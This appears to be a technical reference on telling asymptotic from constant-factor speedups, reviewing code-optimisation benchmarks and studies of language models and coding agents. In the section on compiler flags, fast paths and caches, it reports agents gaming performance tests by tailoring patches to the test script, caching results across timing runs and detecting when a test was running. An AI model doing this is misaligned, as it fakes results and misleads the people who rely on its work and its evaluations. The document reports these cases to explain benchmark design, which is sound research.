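Many faster algorithms store results instead of recalculating them. A route planner, for example, might calculate the distances between all pairs of n addresses once and look them up later. At eight bytes per distance, the table takes 800 megabytes for 10,000 addresses and 20 gigabytes for 50,000. The speedup may rise as n grows, then fall sharply once the table no longer fits in memory.

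Memory limits can have sharp effects. Python's `lru_cache`, which stores a function's results, keeps the 128 most recently used by default. If a program cycles through 128 different requests, every result is in the cache from the second cycle on. With 129 requests, none ever is, because the cache always discards a result just before the program needs it again.

The tester should measure peak memory at each input size and report how both time and memory grow, for instance "time per lookup is lower by a constant factor, but memory rises from Θ(n) to Θ(n²)". *SWE-Opt* measures memory in a separate run because tracking it slows the program down. It also records average memory use over the run, which distinguishes a brief peak from sustained use.

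### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup doubles with n, but the first call is slow | Stored results | Use different contents in every run |
| Speedup disappears after a small change to the input | Early exit or fast path | Change one item; try every real data type |
| Speedup rises at small sizes and then levels off | Start-up time or idle processing units | Subtract the time for an almost empty input; test larger sizes |
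| Speedup rises and later falls back | Old version outgrew the cache first | Compare instruction counts |
| Speedup is huge but steady | Compiled code, vector instructions or more cores | Find the new version's doubling ratio |
| Total barely changes, but the edited part gets much faster | Shared cost | Time each stage; calculate the ceiling |
| Speedup stays near or below 1 despite a better class | Short range or distant crossover | Test larger sizes; estimate the crossover |
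| Speedup rises only when another quantity grows | Second size parameter | Grow each quantity separately |
| Speedup rises towards a known limit | Fixed parameter, such as word width | Work out the largest possible gain |
| Speedup collapses at large sizes | New version ran out of memory | Measure peak memory at each size |

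## What tests on short programs have found

Researchers have given language models two easily confused tasks, writing an efficient program from a problem description and speeding up a working program. Only the speed-up task has an original running time to compare with. The writing task shows whether a model can produce a good algorithm, but a model that can do so may still make only small changes when given slow code.

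### ENAMEL's input levels

ENAMEL, the 2024 benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, tests code written from scratch. It uses 142 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises, and leaves out those that take constant time. A human expert wrote a fast reference solution for each problem. For example, one problem is to check whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. An existing solution tries every triple, which takes O(n³) steps, while the expert's uses a hash set and takes O(n²).

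Each problem has a level 0 of small inputs that checks correctness, followed by three levels of increasingly large inputs, all with the same time limit. In the Fibonacci problem, naive recursion passes only level 0 (n up to 10), a loop also passes level 1 (n up to 30), the matrix method reaches level 2 (n up to 9,000) and doubling reaches level 3 (n up to 10,000). Level 3 therefore separates doubling from the matrix method, although both are in the same complexity class.

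A correct program's score at one level is

f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t\*),

where t is the program's time on the slowest test of that level, t\* is the reference solution's time on its slowest test there, and T is the time limit. Qiu and colleagues set T at twice the reference solution's longest time on any test. A program that reaches the limit scores zero, so nobody needs to know how long it would have run. The program's overall score e is a weighted average of the three levels, with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Incorrect programs score zero.

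This score can't distinguish a worse complexity class from a worse constant factor. Suppose the input grows tenfold from one level to the next and the reference solution is linear, with a longest time of 1 second and therefore a limit of 2 seconds:

| Program | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, linear | 0.01 s | 0.1 s | 1 s | 1.00 |
| Linear, but half as fast | 0.02 s | 0.2 s | 2 s | 0.58 |
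| Quadratic, with little overhead | 0.002 s | 0.2 s | over 2 s | 0.59 |

One program takes ten times as long at level 2 as at level 1, and the other takes a hundred times as long. Averaging the times across levels hides this difference.

To rate a model, Qiu and colleagues use eff@k, the expected score of the best of k attempts at a problem, averaged over all problems:

eff@k = average over problems of E[max(e₁, …, e_k)].

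They estimate it from a larger number n of attempts. With the scores in ascending order, e₍₁₎ to e₍ₙ₎, the estimate for one problem is

Σ C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) × e₍ᵣ₎, summed from r = k to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each weight is the probability that the r-th lowest score is the highest among k attempts picked at random. If three attempts score 0, 0.5 and 0.9, for instance, eff@2 is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3, or about 0.77.

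### GPT-4 and other models of 2024

GPT-4 wrote a correct program on its first attempt for 83.1% of the problems (a pass@1 of 0.831), but its efficiency score, eff@1, was only 0.454. Wrong programs score zero, so the correct ones averaged 0.55 (0.454 divided by 0.831). The solutions supplied with HumanEval scored 0.455 under the same rules, so GPT-4 did about as well as the benchmark's own answers and much worse than an expert trying to write the fastest code.

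Qiu and colleagues also scored two subsets. The algorithm-design subset has 20 problems on which the best algorithm can have a much lower time complexity than the alternatives. The implementation subset has 75 problems on which careful coding makes a large difference. GPT-4 isn't in this comparison, which needs many attempts per problem. These are the scores of four other models:

| Model | Algorithm design: pass@1 | eff@1 | eff@100 | Implementation: pass@1 | eff@1 | eff@100 |
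|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.660 | 0.246 | 0.359 | 0.791 | 0.404 | 0.551 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 0.635 | 0.225 | 0.470 | 0.783 | 0.376 | 0.686 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.692 | 0.149 | 0.266 | 0.772 | 0.360 | 0.513 |
| ChatGPT | 0.488 | 0.120 | 0.483 | 0.715 | 0.337 | 0.633 |

Claude 3 Haiku's correct programs had average efficiency scores of about 0.22 on algorithm design and 0.47 on implementation. The other three models also scored lower on algorithm design. The algorithm subset consists of problems where missing the best algorithm hurts efficiency especially badly, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that models are better at details than at algorithms. The implementation scores were low too. One exercise is to count the capital vowels at even positions in a string. On average, half of the models' programs were correct, but the average efficiency score was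 0.03, because the fast version needs an unusual built-in Python function.

ChatGPT's score on algorithm design rose from 0.120 with one attempt to 0.483 with a hundred, so it could write much faster programs for some of these problems but rarely did so on the first try. Qiu and colleagues also tried asking two models for "the most efficient algorithm", which hardly helped. On the full benchmark, Llama 3 70B went from 0.421 to 0.418 and Mixtral 8x22B from 0.408 to 0.426.

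Mercury, another benchmark from 2024, compares a model's programs with solutions collected online. It is one of two benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues criticised for using mostly random inputs, and its score doesn't separate complexity classes. Code Llama 34B scored 0.424 on Mercury and 0.268 on ENAMEL, but the two scores measure different things. EffiBench-X, from 2025, extends efficiency tests to several programming languages. Chambon and colleagues group it with benchmarks that measure time or memory under fixed conditions, which can't show how a program's time or memory use grows as its input gets larger.

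### Writing a program in a requested class

BigO(Bench), by Chambon and colleagues, can distinguish a better algorithm from a smaller constant factor because it fits a complexity class to each program's measured times. In its generation task, a model gets a problem and a class, such as O(n log n), and must write a correct program in that class. The test set for running time has 311 problems, each with known solutions in several classes. The table gives the single-attempt success rates of four models released in 2024 and 2025.

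| Model | Correct program, any class | Requested class, average | Most efficient class | Every class of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0 | 33.5 | 51.8 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1 | 29.2 | 46.5 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 4.3 |

The last column is the All@1 score, and the best of the 14 models scored 6.5%. All@1 requires deliberately slow programs as well as fast ones. If a problem has linear and quadratic solutions, the model must write one of each, and it fails if it writes the linear program both times. A low score therefore doesn't prove that models can't find good algorithms.

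Nemotron-Ultra's low All@1 score of 6.1% comes largely from the slower classes. The test set has 640 solutions for 311 problems, or about two classes per problem. If every problem had exactly two, the model's average of 33.5% and its 51.8% on the more efficient class would imply about 15% on the slower one. If success on one class were also independent of success on the other, the model would succeed on both about 8% of the time, which is close to its measured score.

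Chambon and colleagues point out that a programmer could turn a linear solution into an n log n one by adding a pointless sort, but the models they tested seldom did this. When asked for a solution in a slower complexity class, reasoning models tended to return the optimal one anyway. A model that didn't know good algorithms would instead have trouble producing the faster solutions.

The 51.8% score also has weaknesses as evidence. The prompt names the complexity class to aim for, a hint that a person with slow code usually can't give. The problems and solutions come from a public dataset older than most of the models, so a model may have memorised the fast solution. Other weaknesses make the score too low. About 20% of Nemotron-Ultra's programs were wrong even without a complexity requirement, and the automatic class labels agreed with a human reviewer's only 84% of the time. The models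 of 2025 could evidently write programs in the best complexity class for many familiar problems, but the score doesn't show whether they could devise equally good algorithms for unfamiliar ones.

*AlgoSkill* (2026) reports higher figures for programs written without a named target. It used a judge to decide whether solutions to 275 programming problems had optimal time complexity. The judge rated 160 of 175 solutions by Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as optimal (91%), and 120 of 127 by GPT-4o (94%). These percentages exclude problems without a definite verdict, and the judge may make mistakes about complexity. Competition problems also tend to have time limits that slow algorithms can't meet, so a program that passes the tests is more likely than ordinary code to have a good time complexity.

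### Naming the class and lowering the constant

BigO(Bench) also has models name the complexity class of an existing program. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B did best, with 64.2% correct, averaged over the classes of each problem. Always answering O(n) would have scored 39.5%. On the most efficient solutions alone, the gap narrows to 75.4% against 68.5%, because so many of them are linear. The model named every class of a problem correctly 41.4% of the time, but wrote correct programs in every class only 4.8% of the time. That fits Chambon and colleagues' observation that models can recognise the slower classes but don't produce them on request.

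In the ranking task, models had to write the fastest program they could within a given class. For each problem, Chambon and colleagues took the best of 20 attempts and compared its constant factor with those of human solutions in the same class. Qwen3 32B beat 44% of the human solutions on average, counting problems where all its attempts failed as zero. On the problems that it and five other models all solved, it beat 79.6%.

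Models were therefore competitive on constant factors once they had a correct program in the right complexity class. But the comparison favours the models, because each gets 20 attempts and competition programmers have little reason to keep tuning a program that already meets the time limit.

### PIE and edits to competition programs

Unlike the tests described so far, PIE directly tests what a model does with somebody else's slow program. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) collected pairs of C++ programs in which a competition programmer had made an earlier solution at least 10% faster. They used 77,967 pairs for training and 978, from 41 other problems, for testing.

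One study measured time on a simulated processor because real machines were too noisy. When it timed 500 pairs of identical programs on ordinary hardware, the supposedly faster copy ran 1.12 times as fast as the other on average. In the top 5% of pairs, the average was 1.91 times.

The scores below are average speedups from 2023. A wrong or slower program counts as a speedup of 1.

| Method | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
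|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instructions only | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4, with similar edits as examples | 2.53 | 3.93 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on selected and synthetic pairs | 3.02 | 6.86 |

The programmers' own edits averaged a 3.66× speedup. Giving GPT-4 relevant examples more than doubled its speedup on a single attempt, so its poor result with plain instructions is weak evidence of what it could do with better guidance.

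Shypula and colleagues then read 120 randomly chosen edits by the trained GPT-3.5 and sorted the changes:

| Kind of change | Share |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 34.15% |
| Input and output | 26.02% |
| Data structure | 21.14% |
| Miscellaneous | 18.70% |

These percentages correspond to 42, 32, 26 and 23 out of 123, so a few edits probably belong to more than one category.

Algorithmic changes are the largest group, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that models make almost only local rewrites. But the categories describe what an edit looks like, which is an unreliable guide to how it affects the growth of running time with input size. If all the algorithmic and data-structure changes lowered the complexity class, and no others did, 55% of the changes would be asymptotic gains. If only half of the algorithmic changes lowered it, and no others did, the figure would be 17%.

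PIE's timings can't narrow this range, because they give only one speedup per program over a fixed set of tests. Shypula and colleagues also removed tests on which many simulated runs took more than two minutes, and those tests are the most likely to show an asymptotic gain.

### AlgoTune and library code

Many competition programs leave obvious room for improvement, whereas AlgoTune takes its reference code from established libraries such as SciPy and scikit-learn. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 154 tasks, including file compression, encryption and matrix calculations. A model edits, runs and profiles its code until it has used up a fixed budget, and AlgoTune keeps the fastest version that passes the correctness tests.

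*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which adapts AlgoTune to a common testing system, describes timing on 100 instances of each task, with ten repetitions per instance. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of new time over old time. This mean gives very little weight to extreme gains. Suppose a model makes nine programs 1.1 times as fast and a tenth program 10,000 times as fast:

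| Average | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, as in AlgoTune | 1.22 |
| Geometric mean | 2.7 |
| Arithmetic mean, as in PIE | 1,001 |

An AlgoTune score can be close to 1 even if a few of the improvements were very large, and it doesn't show whether those improvements were asymptotic. AlgoTune and PIE scores are also not directly comparable.

*SEDIMA* (October 2026) describes a system that improves programs over many rounds and stores lessons from earlier runs. One variant scored 1.67 on the first 20 AlgoTune tasks, averaged over five models and three repeats. One stored lesson recommends replacing a solver for discrete optimisation problems with another from the same library. Such an edit may introduce a different search method, but both solvers can need exponential time on hard inputs, so reading the edit wouldn't show whether running time now grows more slowly with input size on the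 inputs that matter.

There is also some evidence that models stay with standard methods. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RL4RLA*, ran AlgoTune's agent on five problems in linear algebra, and each time it wrote a conventional solver that used no random sampling. One common problem is fitting n unknowns to m equations, where m is much larger than n. Conventional methods take O(mn²) time. Randomised methods first compress the m equations into a much smaller number s, so the factorisation takes about sn² steps. With m = 10,000, n = 50 and s = 500, that is 1.25 million steps instead of 25 million, although compressing the equations and refining the answer take additional time.

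Xiong and colleagues argue that language models favour common code patterns and can miss unusual combinations. Five problems are a small sample, and the comparison is uneven because their own system, which did rediscover randomised methods, worked through a sequence of problems they designed so that each required one new component. A conventional solver may also be the better choice for small matrices.

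### Verified rewrites in Lean

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of a late-2026 model on short functions. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, received 189 functions written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. For each one, the agent had to write a faster function and prove that it gives the same result as the original on every valid input, so a rewrite that only memorised the test answers would fail.

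The agent produced a faster, proved version of 156 functions:

| Best speedup | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 33 | 17% |
| Up to 1.25 | 85 | 45% |
| Above 1.25, up to 2 | 33 | 17% |
| Above 2 | 38 | 20% |

The median speedup was 1.117 and the geometric mean was 1.851, counting unimproved functions as 1. The largest speedup was 128,292.

A few very large speedups explain much of the difference between the two averages. The three largest came from using a formula instead of a loop to add up a series. A fourth function, which finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list, became about 4,468 times as fast. The geometric mean is calculated from the sum of the speedups' logarithms, and these four functions account for about a third of that sum. The geometric mean of the other 185 is about 1.5.

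Several of the large gains Ye and colleagues describe are clearly asymptotic. The original subsequence function can explore 2ⁿ branches on a list of length n, while the new one fills a table in O(n²) steps. Another function generates "ugly numbers", whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. Storing the sequence in an array instead of a list made the function 125 times as fast and removed a quadratic term from its running time, although the loop performs the same steps as before. A function that found whole-number square roots by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on became 21 times as fast when it used a logarithmic-time library routine instead.

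A function that finds the majority element of a list became 3.74 times as fast by stopping once an element had appeared in more than half the positions. The function must still read at least half the list, so this is a constant-factor gain.

The skew suggests many small constant-factor gains and a minority of asymptotic ones. It doesn't establish the proportions, because Ye and colleagues timed each function on a fixed collection of inputs, not at a series of sizes. They ran nine paired trials per function but counted any measured speedup above 1 as an improvement, so some of the smallest improvements could be noise.

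The size of a speedup also depends on the starting code. The programmers who wrote the original functions put correctness ahead of speed and mostly used lists. An exponential search or a loop that adds up a simple series can be sped up in ways that well-written code can't, so a speedup of 128,292 times reflects the old function as much as the model. The proof requirement may reduce the speedups, since the agent might abandon a better algorithm that it can't prove correct in favour of a modest change that it can.

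### From faster functions to faster applications

Ye and colleagues also tested whether faster functions make whole applications faster. They used 17 programs that agents had translated into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. GPT-5.6 Sol chose which functions to optimise and produced 92 proved rewrites, separate from the 189 functions above.

| Measurement | Geometric mean speedup | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
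| 92 rewritten functions | 1.864 | 1.402 |
| 51 application tests | 1.120 | 1.077 |

The largest speedup of a single function was 18.53, far below the record on the standalone functions. The agent could choose its targets here, and all 92 rewrites counted were faster, so the higher median doesn't mean the application code was easier to improve.

Some rewrites lowered the complexity class. One function originally removed duplicates by filtering and rebuilding a list after every insertion, which takes quadratic time. The new version makes one pass with a hash set. Other edits reserved memory in advance or checked for common characters first, which would normally change only the constant factor.

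Amdahl's law explains why the applications gained less. If the rewritten functions ran 1.864 times as fast and had taken up 23% of an application's running time before the rewrite, the whole application would be 1.12 times as fast. This estimate is rough because the two averages cover different measurements. Even if the rewritten functions took no time at all, the application would be only 1.3 times as fast. The optimised Lean applications still took nearly seven times as long as the original programs on average.

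## What tests on real code bases have found

In a large code base, a model has to find the slow code before it can speed it up. Benchmarks of this work give a coding agent an open-source project as it was before a human expert optimised it. The agent tries to make the project faster, and its version is compared with the expert's.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 such tasks from ten projects, including the numerical library NumPy and the image library Pillow. The agent gets the code, a script for building it and a performance test. About 60% of the tasks need changes in languages other than Python, such as C or Rust. A patch succeeds if the patched code gives correct output and reaches at least 95% of the expert version's speed.

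On a single attempt, the best model, Claude 4.0, succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks and GPT-4o on none. Two other models got ten attempts per task and reached about 15%. These results date from May 2025, and all six models tested have since had successors, so the 5% figure is out of date.

Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-FFICIENCY*, tested newer models on 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. The agent gets the whole code base and a slow script, and has to work out for itself which existing tests its changes might break. Instead of a pass or fail, each patch gets a speedup ratio:

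SR = speedup from the model's patch / speedup from the expert's patch.

If the expert makes the script 5 times as fast and the model makes it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 0.24. An incorrect patch counts as a speedup of 1, which would give a ratio of 0.2 here. The best of 15 models, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 0.225 overall. Even this comparison is a little dated, since its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.2 and the Lean tests in the previous section used GPT-5.6 Sol.

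Both benchmarks measure how close a model comes to an expert, not whether its patch lowers the complexity class. A ratio of 1 means that the model did as well as the expert on that script, which could happen if both patches lowered the complexity class or if neither did.

### Harmonic and geometric means

Each task in GSO has several performance tests, and the benchmark averages their speedups. Shetty and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because agents could exploit the geometric mean. If a patch makes one test 1,000 times as fast and slows another to a tenth of its old speed, the geometric mean is 10, which looks like a large improvement. The harmonic mean is 2/(0.001 + 10), or about 0.2, which is a slowdown.

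The harmonic mean gives the overall speedup if every test took the same time before the patch. If each of the two tests took one second, they now take 0.001 and 10 seconds. The total has risen from 2 seconds to about 10, so the pair runs at a fifth of its old speed. But if the first test originally took 1,000 seconds and the second took one, the total has fallen from 1,001 seconds to 11, which most users would welcome.

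Neither mean shows how a speedup changes with input size. In this constructed example, one patch takes quadratic time and the other linear time:

| Input size | Quadratic patch | Linear patch | Speedup of linear over quadratic | Speedup of quadratic over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 ms | 10 ms | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 ms | 100 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 s | 1 s | 10 | 0.1 |
| Harmonic mean | | | 0.27 | 0.27 |
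| Geometric mean | | | 1 | 1 |

If the expert wrote the quadratic patch and the agent wrote the linear one, the agent gets 0.27 and falls below GSO's threshold of 0.95. It gets the same 0.27 if the roles are reversed. The score therefore penalises an agent that finds a better algorithm if that algorithm is slow on the small tests.

### Beating the expert on 52% of tasks and scoring 0.148

SWE-fficiency also uses the harmonic mean, but across tasks. This is why GPT-5.2 scored only 0.148 overall even though its patches were faster than the expert's on 52% of the tasks.

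The harmonic mean adds up the reciprocals of the ratios, so a win can do very little to offset a bad loss. A task with a ratio of 2 contributes 0.5 to the sum, and a task with a ratio of 0.01 contributes 100. Ma and colleagues limit the damage by raising every ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, but a task at that floor still contributes 1,000. Three very different systems could get about the same score as GPT-5.2:

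| Hypothetical results on 498 tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| 15% of the expert's speedup on every task | 0.15 |
| 1.2 times the expert's speedup on half the tasks, 8% of it on the other half | 0.15 |
| The expert's speedup on 495 tasks, the floor on three | 0.14 |

GPT-5.2's score of 0.148 means that the reciprocals of its ratios average 6.8. The 52% of tasks it won contribute at most 0.52 to that average, so the harmonic mean of its ratios on the other 48% must be between 0.07 and 0.08. On those tasks, it either typically fell far short or fell extremely short on a handful.

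Claude 4.5 Opus beat the expert on 43% of tasks, less often than GPT-5.2 did, but still scored higher. The same calculation gives it about 0.13 to 0.14 on the tasks it didn't win. It avoided more of the worst shortfalls and broke the tests slightly less often (9% of patches, compared with 11%).

A model can fall furthest short of the expert only where the expert's speedup was very large. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000 times, and a model that makes that script 200 times as fast still gets the minimum score. Ma and colleagues found that models match experts on scripts that run briefly and have little room for improvement, but fall behind on long-running scripts and on those the expert sped up greatly. The length of the expert's patch made little difference.

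That pattern could reflect a weakness at finding asymptotic gains, which can produce very large speedups, or at finding large constant-factor gains, such as moving a Python loop into compiled code. The benchmark has one script per task, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Compiler flags, fast paths and caches

Shetty and colleagues describe many of the agents' edits in GSO as "lazy" optimisations. One model added the `-O3` compiler flag to Pillow, which already used optimised builds by default. Another added a special path to a NumPy text-alignment function, but the path worked only if the input arrays had matching shapes. A third edit replaced a pandas date-formatting function with a wrapper that returned quickly for one monthly format and called the old function for everything else.

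OpenAI's o4-mini made minimal edits of this kind in nearly 30% of its runs. Agents also tended to stop early. Three-quarters of the runs ended within 100 steps, even with a budget of 200 or more.

Two of the paper's other results suggest that a lack of better ideas is only part of the explanation. With ten attempts, o4-mini solved about 21% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4% of those that needed other languages. When Shetty and colleagues gave it written descriptions of the expert's strategy, including which files to change, it still solved only 5.7% of tasks on a single attempt. For many tasks the obstacle was evidently carrying out the change, often in C, rather than coming up with it.

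Some agents did find better algorithms. In one task, o4-mini rewrote image-loading code to read only the essential metadata instead of decompressing whole frames. Shetty and colleagues describe this as a change from O(n²) to O(n), where the human developer had only added a simple check. In another, Claude 3.5 calculated the exact size of an array in advance, while the human version still enlarged the array repeatedly, in better increments. Claude 3.5 also beat the expert, but perhaps only by a constant factor, because the total copying was already linear if the human version enlarged the array by a fixed proportion each time.

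Ma and colleagues report similar patterns in newer models. Agents tended to add caches, early exits and checks of whether two objects were identical. The experts more often reduced the time spent on each item, for example by keeping data in a compact format or moving a loop into compiled code.

Reducing the time per item is also a constant-factor gain, so this contrast does not show that people find better algorithms while models use local tricks, although it is sometimes read that way. The experts' edits differ mainly in that they help on nearly every input, while a cache or fast path helps only when its condition holds. Such conditions can also distort the speedup curve, as the section on misleading measurements explained.

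Some agents wrote patches tailored to the test script. One patch made a pandas function return a table unchanged instead of processing it. Others replaced a basic NumPy function for the whole library, which sped up the script but broke unrelated code. While Ma and colleagues were developing the benchmark, some agents also wrote code that saved results from one timing run for the next, or that inspected the chain of function calls to detect a test. The benchmark now rejects both methods.

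Ma and colleagues also examined where agents make their changes. They divided each expert speedup among the functions the expert had edited, and found that over 68% of the gain came from functions the model never edited, though the model worked in the same files as the expert in more than 55% of cases.

The 68% figure doesn't mean that the models missed 68% of the available speedup, because a model can remove the same inefficiency as the expert by changing a different part of the code. Suppose one function calls another n times, and each call searches a list of n items. Turning the list into a set inside the second function's module removes the quadratic cost, and so does changing the first function to make a single call. The figure is stronger evidence when combined with the low scores and with cases such as one pandas task, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimised a function deep in the call chain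 and the expert got a much larger gain nearer the top.

### Two edits to pandas

Another pandas task shows that two edits can differ greatly in speed even when they leave the code in the same complexity class. The task involves comparisons on a column stored in Arrow, a format that keeps values of one type together in memory. A comparison produces a column of true, false and missing values, which the old code converted into general Python objects that are slow to create and handle. The expert's patch avoided creating these objects by keeping the true and false values in one compact array and marking the missing ones in another. With the patch, the script ran 20.5 times as fast.

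Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for results with no missing values. Its version was 2.3 times as fast as the original, for a ratio of 0.11.

Both edits still have to process every value in the column. Suppose the original took 205 nanoseconds per value, the model's version 89 and the expert's 10:

| Values in the column | Original | Model's patch | Expert's patch | Model's speedup | Expert's speedup |
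|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 205 ms | 89 ms | 10 ms | 2.3 | 20.5 |
| 2 million | 410 ms | 178 ms | 20 ms | 2.3 | 20.5 |
| 4 million | 820 ms | 356 ms | 40 ms | 2.3 | 20.5 |

These invented times show what a tester would see if both gains are constant factors, as the code suggests. The expert's patch is about nine times faster at every size, and all three versions are Θ(n). To check this, the tester would time them on columns of several lengths, with and without missing values, because the model's fast path may not speed up columns with missing values.

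Models can win in the same way. In a task on turning a pandas column into a dictionary, the expert made the script 1.38 times as fast by avoiding a temporary pair for each entry. GPT-5 mini made it 1.98 times as fast by first converting the column into an ordinary Python list. The model's version was over 40% faster than the expert's, although both still visit every entry.

### Results on varying workloads

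*SWE-Opt* comes closest to testing the kind of gain, because it varies the workload in each of its 102 tasks. It also ignores any change that is less than about twice the measurement noise. These are the results for three models working as agents, which could explore the code and revise their patches for up to 50 steps:

| Patches by | Correct | Detectable change in running time | Average speedup where detectable | Detectable change in peak memory |
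|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 1.18 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 25.29 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | 1.29 | none |
| Human experts | not given | 93.1% | 15.48 | 70.6% |

Most of the models' patches were correct but made no measurable difference to speed. Some of the detectable changes may be slowdowns. In a separate test where the models wrote one patch without exploring the code, GPT-5.2 had an average speedup of 0.69, where a value below 1 means the code became slower.

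Claude Sonnet 4.6's average speedup of 25.29 is higher than the experts' 15.48, but it covers only 15 tasks and comes from a few extreme cases. Because it is an arithmetic mean, one task with a speedup of 360 and fourteen with 1.3 would be enough to produce about the same figure.

The results seem to conflict with SWE-fficiency, where GPT-5.2 made 86% of the scripts at least somewhat faster. One likely reason is that SWE-fficiency gives the agent the script that it will use for timing, so the agent can measure each attempt and keep what works. *SWE-Opt* describes the slow operation but hides its performance tests. The two also differ in agent software, number of steps, choice of projects and treatment of noise. Still, the gap suggests that a model's speedup on a script it has seen poorly predicts its speedup on other inputs.

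One of the few large successes is the patch from the beginning of this reference, whose speedup grows with input size over the whole tested range and reaches around 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in a single attempt, after receiving the files that the expert had changed. The task concerns a function in xarray, a library for labelled arrays. The function collects sliding windows over a series of measurements and keeps only some of them.

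This is hard to see in the overall score, which is a harmonic mean across input sizes. In that setting, only two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's patches had a detectable effect on running time. Their scores averaged 6.67, so neither can be above 13.4, even though one patch's curve reaches 100.

Models also find it difficult to write good workloads. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert's patch and the relevant files, and asked it to write a script that would demonstrate the patch's speedup. In 47% of cases, the patch produced no significant speedup on the model's script. Human-written scripts showed a larger improvement than the model's 76% of the time. Someone who asks a model to optimise a function and then write the test for it could therefore easily reject a good edit. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older and smaller model, so newer ones may do better.

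### Agents and people in open-source projects

Benchmarks use tasks where an expert found a substantial improvement, but everyday performance work is more mixed. To see whether agents make different changes from people there, Peng and colleagues compared the two halves of the sample described earlier. One half is 1,130 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject) from coding agents, and the other is 1,130 with no sign of AI involvement. The latest pull requests are from June 2026.

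The study sorts optimisations into a catalogue of 59 patterns in nine categories. Three language models labelled each pull request, and a label counted if at least two of them agreed, which happened for 92% of the sample. These are the two largest categories and the one with the biggest difference between agents and people:

| Category | Patterns in the catalogue | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
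| Memory and data locality | 12 | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 21.2% | 20.8% |
| Input, output and synchronisation | 7 | 8.8% | 12.0% |

About a fifth of the changes were to the algorithm, for both agents and people. Agents used 44 of the 59 patterns and people used 43. Since people also leave the algorithm alone in most of their optimisations, the fact that models do so isn't by itself a sign that they are worse at algorithms.

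The labels aren't perfect. In an earlier, smaller study, Peng and colleagues checked a sample of labels on which two models agreed and found that about 10% were wrong. With an error rate like that, the difference between 21.2% and 20.8% is meaningless, but the errors would have to be heavily biased towards one group to hide a large difference.

As with PIE, a more serious limitation is that the categories describe the method, not the growth rate. One pattern in the database category replaces N separate queries with one, so the program makes one trip to the database instead of N but still processes N rows. A switch from a list to a set counts as a data structure change even when it lowers the growth rate, and a change labelled "algorithm" may only save a constant factor. The true share of asymptotic gains could therefore be above or below 21%.

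Similar shares also don't prove equal skill, because the agents and the people weren't working on the same bottlenecks. Peng and colleagues point out that agents may have learned from human code which opportunities to look for, and may miss the same ones people do. Maintainers accepted 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the human ones, but they can reject a change for many reasons unrelated to its speed.

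The descriptions of these changes rarely contain enough evidence to settle the kind of gain. Some form of validation accompanied 82.3% of the agents' pull requests and 80.6% of the human ones. The two groups relied on different kinds:

| Main evidence, where there was any | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Profiler output | 2.1% | 2.4% |
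| Informal claims | 0.4% | 1.1% |

An unmeasured claim such as "this is now O(n)" counts as reasoning about the code, a kind of evidence that agents have been using less. In the second quarter of 2026, benchmarks were the main evidence in 60.1% of agents' validated changes and 58.7% of humans'.

A benchmark at one input size still doesn't show how running time grows. Among the pull requests with validation, only 1% to 5% reported any figure on scalability, which covers performance under growing load but also with more threads or workers. So at most about 5% could have included something like a doubling test, and probably fewer did. Peng and colleagues extracted these figures by searching the text for keywords and numbers. This would miss graphs posted as images, but those are unlikely to change the percentages much.

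Reports of increased memory use are nearly as rare. Of 96 changes that added caching or buffering and were reported to increase speed, 17 were also reported to increase memory use.

### An agent on a minimum-cut program

*Agentic Algorithm Engineering* (Bader, Chhabra and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents can remove asymptotic inefficiencies from a mature program. The team's program, VieCut, solves the minimum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the least total weight. Several members of the team had spent years tuning VieCut by hand.

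An agent based on Claude Opus 5 worked on the code in a loop. For each experiment, it wrote down a hypothesis about what was slow, predicted the effect of a change, made the change and timed the program on 53 networks. The change was kept only if the geometric mean of the running times improved and the program still gave the same answer for every network. The agent ran 44 experiments for about $350, and 23 of the changes were kept.

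| Networks | Number | Speedup, one thread | Speedup, 32 threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web and social networks | 20 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
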